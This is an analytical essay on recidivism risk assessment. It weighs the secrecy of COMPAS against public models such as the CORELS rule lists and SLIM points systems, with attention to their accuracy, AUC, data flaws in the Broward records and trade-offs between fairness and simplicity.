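Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. She would instead let companies protect real secrets with court orders that let the defence see a method but not share it. The makers of STRmix, a DNA analysis program, already give defendants access to its source code on these terms.

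That would have helped Loomis, but it wouldn't let researchers or the public examine the formula. Rudin argued in an op-ed that New York City should not allow proprietary models for risk assessment at all. Publishing a list of inputs wouldn't be enough either. Garrett and Stevenson (2020), in *Open Risk Assessment*, found that key choices behind the risk tool for federal prisons, including its risk thresholds, were unverifiable or poorly supported.

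In 2020, Rudin and her coauthors wrote that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they called "a big change". A patent would stop competitors from using the method for a limited time, even though the method was public. But Severson still described the weights as proprietary in 2026, so the move doesn't seem to have made them public.

### Judges and abolition

Alexandra Chouldechova agrees that transparency is important but doubts that a simple public formula is enough. In her commentary, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), she objects that algorithms "do not do very much", because they inform decisions that people make. Risk is only one consideration, and there is no equation for combining it with the others. Rodríguez's case supports her, since the board saw the same high score both times but reached opposite decisions six months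 apart.

Rudin and colleagues accept that a formula shouldn't make the decision, but they think this strengthens their case, because a judge who has to combine a score with other facts needs to know what is already in it. The COMPAS recidivism scores, for example, leave out the current charge. One man in the Broward data faced a kidnapping charge, had no prior record and got the lowest score, 1. A judge who didn't know about the omission might think the score had taken the kidnapping charge into account. Brandon Garrett similarly argues that the court in Loomis relied on judges' freedom to discount a score, even though judges understand the formula no better than the defence does.

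According to the rejoinder, Shawn Bushway worries that decisions based entirely on criminal history ignore people's efforts to change, such as joining a re-entry programme. Rudin and her coauthors reply that they don't want decisions to depend only on age and criminal history. They would add programme data where it is reliable, and otherwise let judges adjust a known baseline, perhaps only downwards. This is sensible, though the San Francisco case suggests that people don't always check a score even when they can.

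Other critics want to end the use of these tools. Local News Matters' *Replacing cash bail* (2020) reports that 27 academics withdrew their support for pretrial risk scores. They objected that the tools treat the likelihood of arrest for any reason as the risk of violence, so they label many people as dangerous without good grounds.

Rudin opposes abolishing risk assessment tools. In *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin argue that no evidence shows that the tools make bias worse, and that courts shouldn't dismiss them for being imperfect. The rejoinder adds that judges who decide without data are also black boxes, and more biased and inconsistent ones. Designers can correct a formula for everyone at once, which nobody can do with judges. After French's murder, San Francisco's public defender, Jeff Adachi, also told KPBS that the score was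 imperfect but better than cash bail.

None of this answers the 27 academics' objection, because a public formula that predicts arrests has the same flaw as a secret one. Rudin's comparison also depends on how judges decide with and without a score. She and her coauthors didn't measure that in the COMPAS paper or the rejoinder.

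## Can a few public rules predict as well as COMPAS?

Rudin and colleagues think COMPAS doesn't predict reoffending much better than a public formula could. If it did, a county might reasonably accept its secrecy. As it is, they see "no good reason" to keep using complicated proprietary models to predict recidivism. Their best-known evidence is a list of three rules.

### Three rules

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe CORELS, a program that searches for the best short rule list for a set of data. Rudin is one of the five authors. They gave it the sex, age, juvenile record and number of prior offences of people in the Broward data, and it usually produced this list:

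1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The fourth line is a default and doesn't count as a rule. Consider three invented people:

- A 19-year-old man with no record fits the first rule, so the prediction is a new charge.
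- A 30-year-old woman with three prior offences fits none of the rules, so the prediction is no new charge. One more offence would reverse it.
- A 20-year-old woman with three prior offences also fits none of them. If her record stays the same, the prediction changes to a new charge when she turns 21 and back again when she turns 23.

The third case is hard to defend. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues say that they don't recommend using this list, and that seeing what a model computes allows people to criticize it. Openness also helps readers catch misprints. The opening figure of the CORELS paper gives the second age range as 21 to 23, and the rejoinder gives the first as 19 to 20. Both look like mistakes, because neither range matches the age categories the CORELS paper lists.

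### How CORELS finds the list

CORELS gives every possible list a score, and lower is better:

R = share of records predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

The penalty λ discourages long lists. Angelino and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.005 for the Broward data, so an extra rule is worth including only if it removes at least five errors per 1,000 records. When they raised the penalty to 0.02, the list had only one rule, which predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences.

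The program had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences". There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so it builds lists one rule at a time and abandons hopeless ones early. It can do this because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, which means that later rules can't undo an earlier rule's mistakes. If a partial list has K rules, then for every list that begins with them:

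R ≥ share of records the K rules already get wrong + λK

Suppose the best list so far has a score of 0.350, and a different pair of opening rules already gets 34.5% of the records wrong. Any list that starts with that pair must score at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so CORELS can discard all of them at once.

The search ends when the program has examined or ruled out every list, which proves that the best one it found is optimal. On the Broward data, the program found the best list in about a second and proved it optimal in about a minute. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules by brute force would take about 21 million years.

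The proof that a rule list is "optimal" applies only to the training records, the available conditions and the chosen penalty. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new people, and the score doesn't measure fairness. But if even the best list predicted badly, researchers would know that no list of that kind could do well on those records.

### A tie in Broward County

Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 complete records among ProPublica's 7,214. They split the records into ten parts and built ten lists, each from nine of the parts, testing each list on the part left out. Seven of the ten lists contained the three rules above, in some order, and the other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25. Like ProPublica, they treated a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending.

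Across the ten parts, the rule lists had a mean accuracy of 0.665 (standard deviation 0.018) and COMPAS had a mean accuracy of 0.660 (standard deviation 0.019). This is a tie, because the difference is only five people in 1,000, and with about 690 people in each part, chance alone would make accuracy vary by about 0.018. Eight other statistical and machine-learning methods, including random forests, did about equally well.

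Neither COMPAS nor the rule lists predicted very well. By ProPublica's counts, 45% of the 7,214 people reoffended within two years, so someone who always predicted "no" would be right 55% of the time. COMPAS and the rule lists make only about a quarter fewer errors than that person would.

Even this comparison makes them look better than they are. Matias Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* explains that ProPublica removed people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept many who had. This inflated the reoffending rate, which is about 36% after correction. Always predicting "no" would then be right about 64% of the time. If COMPAS kept the overall false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica reported (32% and 37%), it would be right about 66% of the time, two points better.

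The two methods probably still tie despite the mistake, since Angelino and colleagues tested both on the same records. But CORELS also learned its rules from the inflated data, and corrected data might produce different rules. The example also shows why accuracy is a crude measure, because always predicting "no" would never identify anyone who reoffends.

The rule lists' error rates also had racial gaps similar to those of COMPAS. Besides the difference in age, Angelino and colleagues point to the longer records of Black people in the data, who averaged 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white people.

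CORELS never chose a rule that mentioned race, even when race was available. This is only weak evidence that race doesn't help prediction, because CORELS would also reject a useful rule if it removed fewer than five errors per 1,000. In a more direct test, reported in a table in the 2020 COMPAS paper, Rudin and colleagues predicted reoffending with four methods. Adding race changed the error rate by at most 0.7 percentage points, and two of the methods did slightly worse with it.

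Simpler methods may be slightly less accurate. In the same table, the error rate without race was 33.0% for logistic regression and 30.6% for a support vector machine, a more flexible method.

### Two features, and Northpointe's answer

Three features may be more than necessary. When Angelino and colleagues limited CORELS to age and prior offences, it found the same two rules all ten times: predict a new charge for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Their accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS.

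Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, reached a similar result with a linear formula that used the same two features. They also found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. Angelino and colleagues add that users would need a calculator for the linear formula but not for a rule list.

Northpointe objected to the count of 137 inputs and took the similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS predicts about as well as a good risk tool should. That doesn't explain what an agency gains from the secret formula.

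Northpointe's better argument, as Rudin and colleagues report it, is that COMPAS is a suite of scores for different uses, each based on criminological theory. They reply that the data don't support models built on this theory any better than models built without it. That answers Northpointe on the recidivism scores, but a probation officer can't use a three-rule list to decide whether someone needs drug treatment.

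### Was it a fair test of COMPAS?

The comparison reduced COMPAS's ten levels to two. Someone with a score of 5 and someone with a score of 10 both counted as a "yes", though a judge might treat them differently. The usual way to assess a full scale is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

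Lecture slides from the Santa Fe Institute put the AUC of COMPAS at 0.69 to 0.71. For a yes/no prediction, the AUC is the average of the share of reoffenders flagged and the share of non-reoffenders not flagged. On ProPublica's figures, that is (63% + 68%) / 2, or about 0.65. Reducing the COMPAS score to two levels therefore loses some of its ability to rank people. The CORELS list has only two levels, and it was trained directly for accuracy on yes/no predictions.

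CORELS also had an advantage because it was trained on Broward defendants and tested on others from the same county, while Northpointe didn't build COMPAS specifically for Broward. Rudin and colleagues add that the county used the COMPAS score meant for parole to make pretrial decisions, which may have put COMPAS at a further disadvantage.

Another problem is that the outcome, new charges, reflects policing and can also depend on the score itself. A high score may lead a judge to detain someone, which leaves that person less chance to reoffend. Brubach, Desmarais and colleagues argue that such problems make datasets like this one poor benchmarks. A tie between simple rules and COMPAS on this data is a good reason to doubt that COMPAS has a large advantage, but other places and outcomes have to be tested separately.

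### Points systems for six kinds of arrest

In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015), Zeng, Ustun and Rudin tested simple models on a much larger group, 33,796 prisoners released in 15 states in 1994. The models predicted six outcomes over three years, using 48 yes/no variables on subjects such as age, prior arrests and time served, but not race.

Their method, SLIM, produces a points system. The user adds or subtracts up to 10 whole points for each of at most eight facts about a person, and predicts an arrest if the total passes a threshold. Like CORELS, SLIM searches directly for a model that makes few errors and has few parts. The researchers also trained 19 versions for each outcome, with different penalties for missed offenders and false alarms. This partly addresses the problem of a single cut-off, because officials could choose a version with few false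 alarms for sentencing and one that misses fewer offenders for screening.

The table gives AUCs for the one-third of prisoners the researchers set aside for testing. CART is a common method for building decision trees.

| New arrest for | Share of prisoners | SLIM | Best other method | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Drug offence | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
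| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

SLIM came within 0.02 of the best method for the first five outcomes. It was well behind for fatal violence, though that estimate is uncertain because the test group contained only about 80 such arrests. Still, a judge may care about fatal violence most, and the result doesn't support a general claim that simple models predict as well as complex ones.

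CART did much worse than SLIM on every outcome except arrest of any kind. It chooses its splits one at a time without searching for the best overall model, and for the rarest outcomes it mostly predicted no arrest. A readable model can therefore predict poorly, and Zeng and colleagues put much of their effort into searching for the best one.

### Florida and Kentucky

The SLIM study didn't include COMPAS. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) later included it in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*. They also predicted probabilities instead of yes/no outcomes, which makes for a fairer comparison with a ten-level score. Using records from Broward County and Kentucky, they predicted six types of reoffending (general, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) over both six months and two years, for a total of twelve outcomes. They counted a new charge only if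 it led to a conviction.

The more complicated models did not perform significantly better than the interpretable ones on any of the twelve outcomes. The researchers also compared their models with COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, the score San Francisco used in the Mims case. In the abstract, they say that several interpretable models were more accurate than both, but elsewhere in the paper they say, more cautiously, that theirs did "approximately as well as—sometimes better than" existing tools. Some of the interpretable models fit in a one-page table, but others need a set of graphs and are less simple than a rule list.

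They also found that models trained in one state tended to perform worse in the other, so they recommend building a model for each place and updating it over time. This supports the idea that CORELS had an advantage in Broward County because it was trained on data from there, and it makes replacing COMPAS more complicated. Rudin and colleagues argue that academics can create good models at no cost to the justice system, so governments don't need to protect trade secrets to get companies to develop them. But somebody would still have to collect good local records, check the model and keep retraining it for years.

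A public score can also predict worse than COMPAS. The Santa Fe slides list an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66 for the Public Safety Assessment, below their range for COMPAS, and present this as a possible "tradeoff for transparency". The slides don't show that the figures come from similar defendants, so the formulas may not explain all of the difference. Wang and colleagues offer a more encouraging explanation, that a public model can do better if researchers fit it to the place where officials will use it.

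Arnold Ventures, whose foundation created the Public Safety Assessment, partly funded both the study by Wang and colleagues and the 2020 COMPAS paper, so it funded criticism of a competitor to its own free tool. But Wang and colleagues reported that their models outperformed the Public Safety Assessment and that its higher scores failed one of their fairness tests, so there is no obvious sign that the money shaped the findings.

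### Can simplicity make a model less fair?

In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova accepts that simple models may estimate risk accurately. She also raises the possibility that simplicity conflicts with fairness, drawing on *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. They argue that a simple rule has to treat people with different risks alike, and that there is a more complex rule that is both more accurate and fairer to a disadvantaged group.

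An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 people have more than three prior offences. Sixty are under 45, and 42 of those reoffend. The other 40 are older, and only 12 of those reoffend. A rule that flags all 100 makes 46 mistakes. A longer rule that flags only the 60 under 45 makes 30 mistakes, and it avoids wrongly flagging 28 older people. If most of those 28 are Black, the longer rule also reduces the false positive rate for Black people.

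Rudin and colleagues reply that Kleinberg and Mullainathan start from one complex model and ask what is lost by simplifying it. In practice, many models usually have about the same accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Some may be simple, some may be fair, and one may be both. So researchers should search among them from the start instead of choosing a complex model and then simplifying it.

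The Broward results support the first half of this reply, since very different methods were about equally accurate there. But they don't show that any of the equally accurate models is fairer. The CORELS lists had about the same racial gaps as COMPAS, and the rejoinder says only that a better balance "may be possible".

Wang and colleagues' fairness results help only a little. Two of their interpretable models in Kentucky approximately met two fairness standards for Black and white defendants. But these standards are close to the ones Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, and meeting them doesn't remove the gap in false positives between the two groups.

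Angelino and colleagues also report that existing techniques for enforcing fairness generally require transformations that people can't interpret. This suggests that Chouldechova's worry is a practical one, at least with those techniques. They say researchers could instead build fairness limits into the CORELS search, but would first have to rework its code and its method for ruling out lists.
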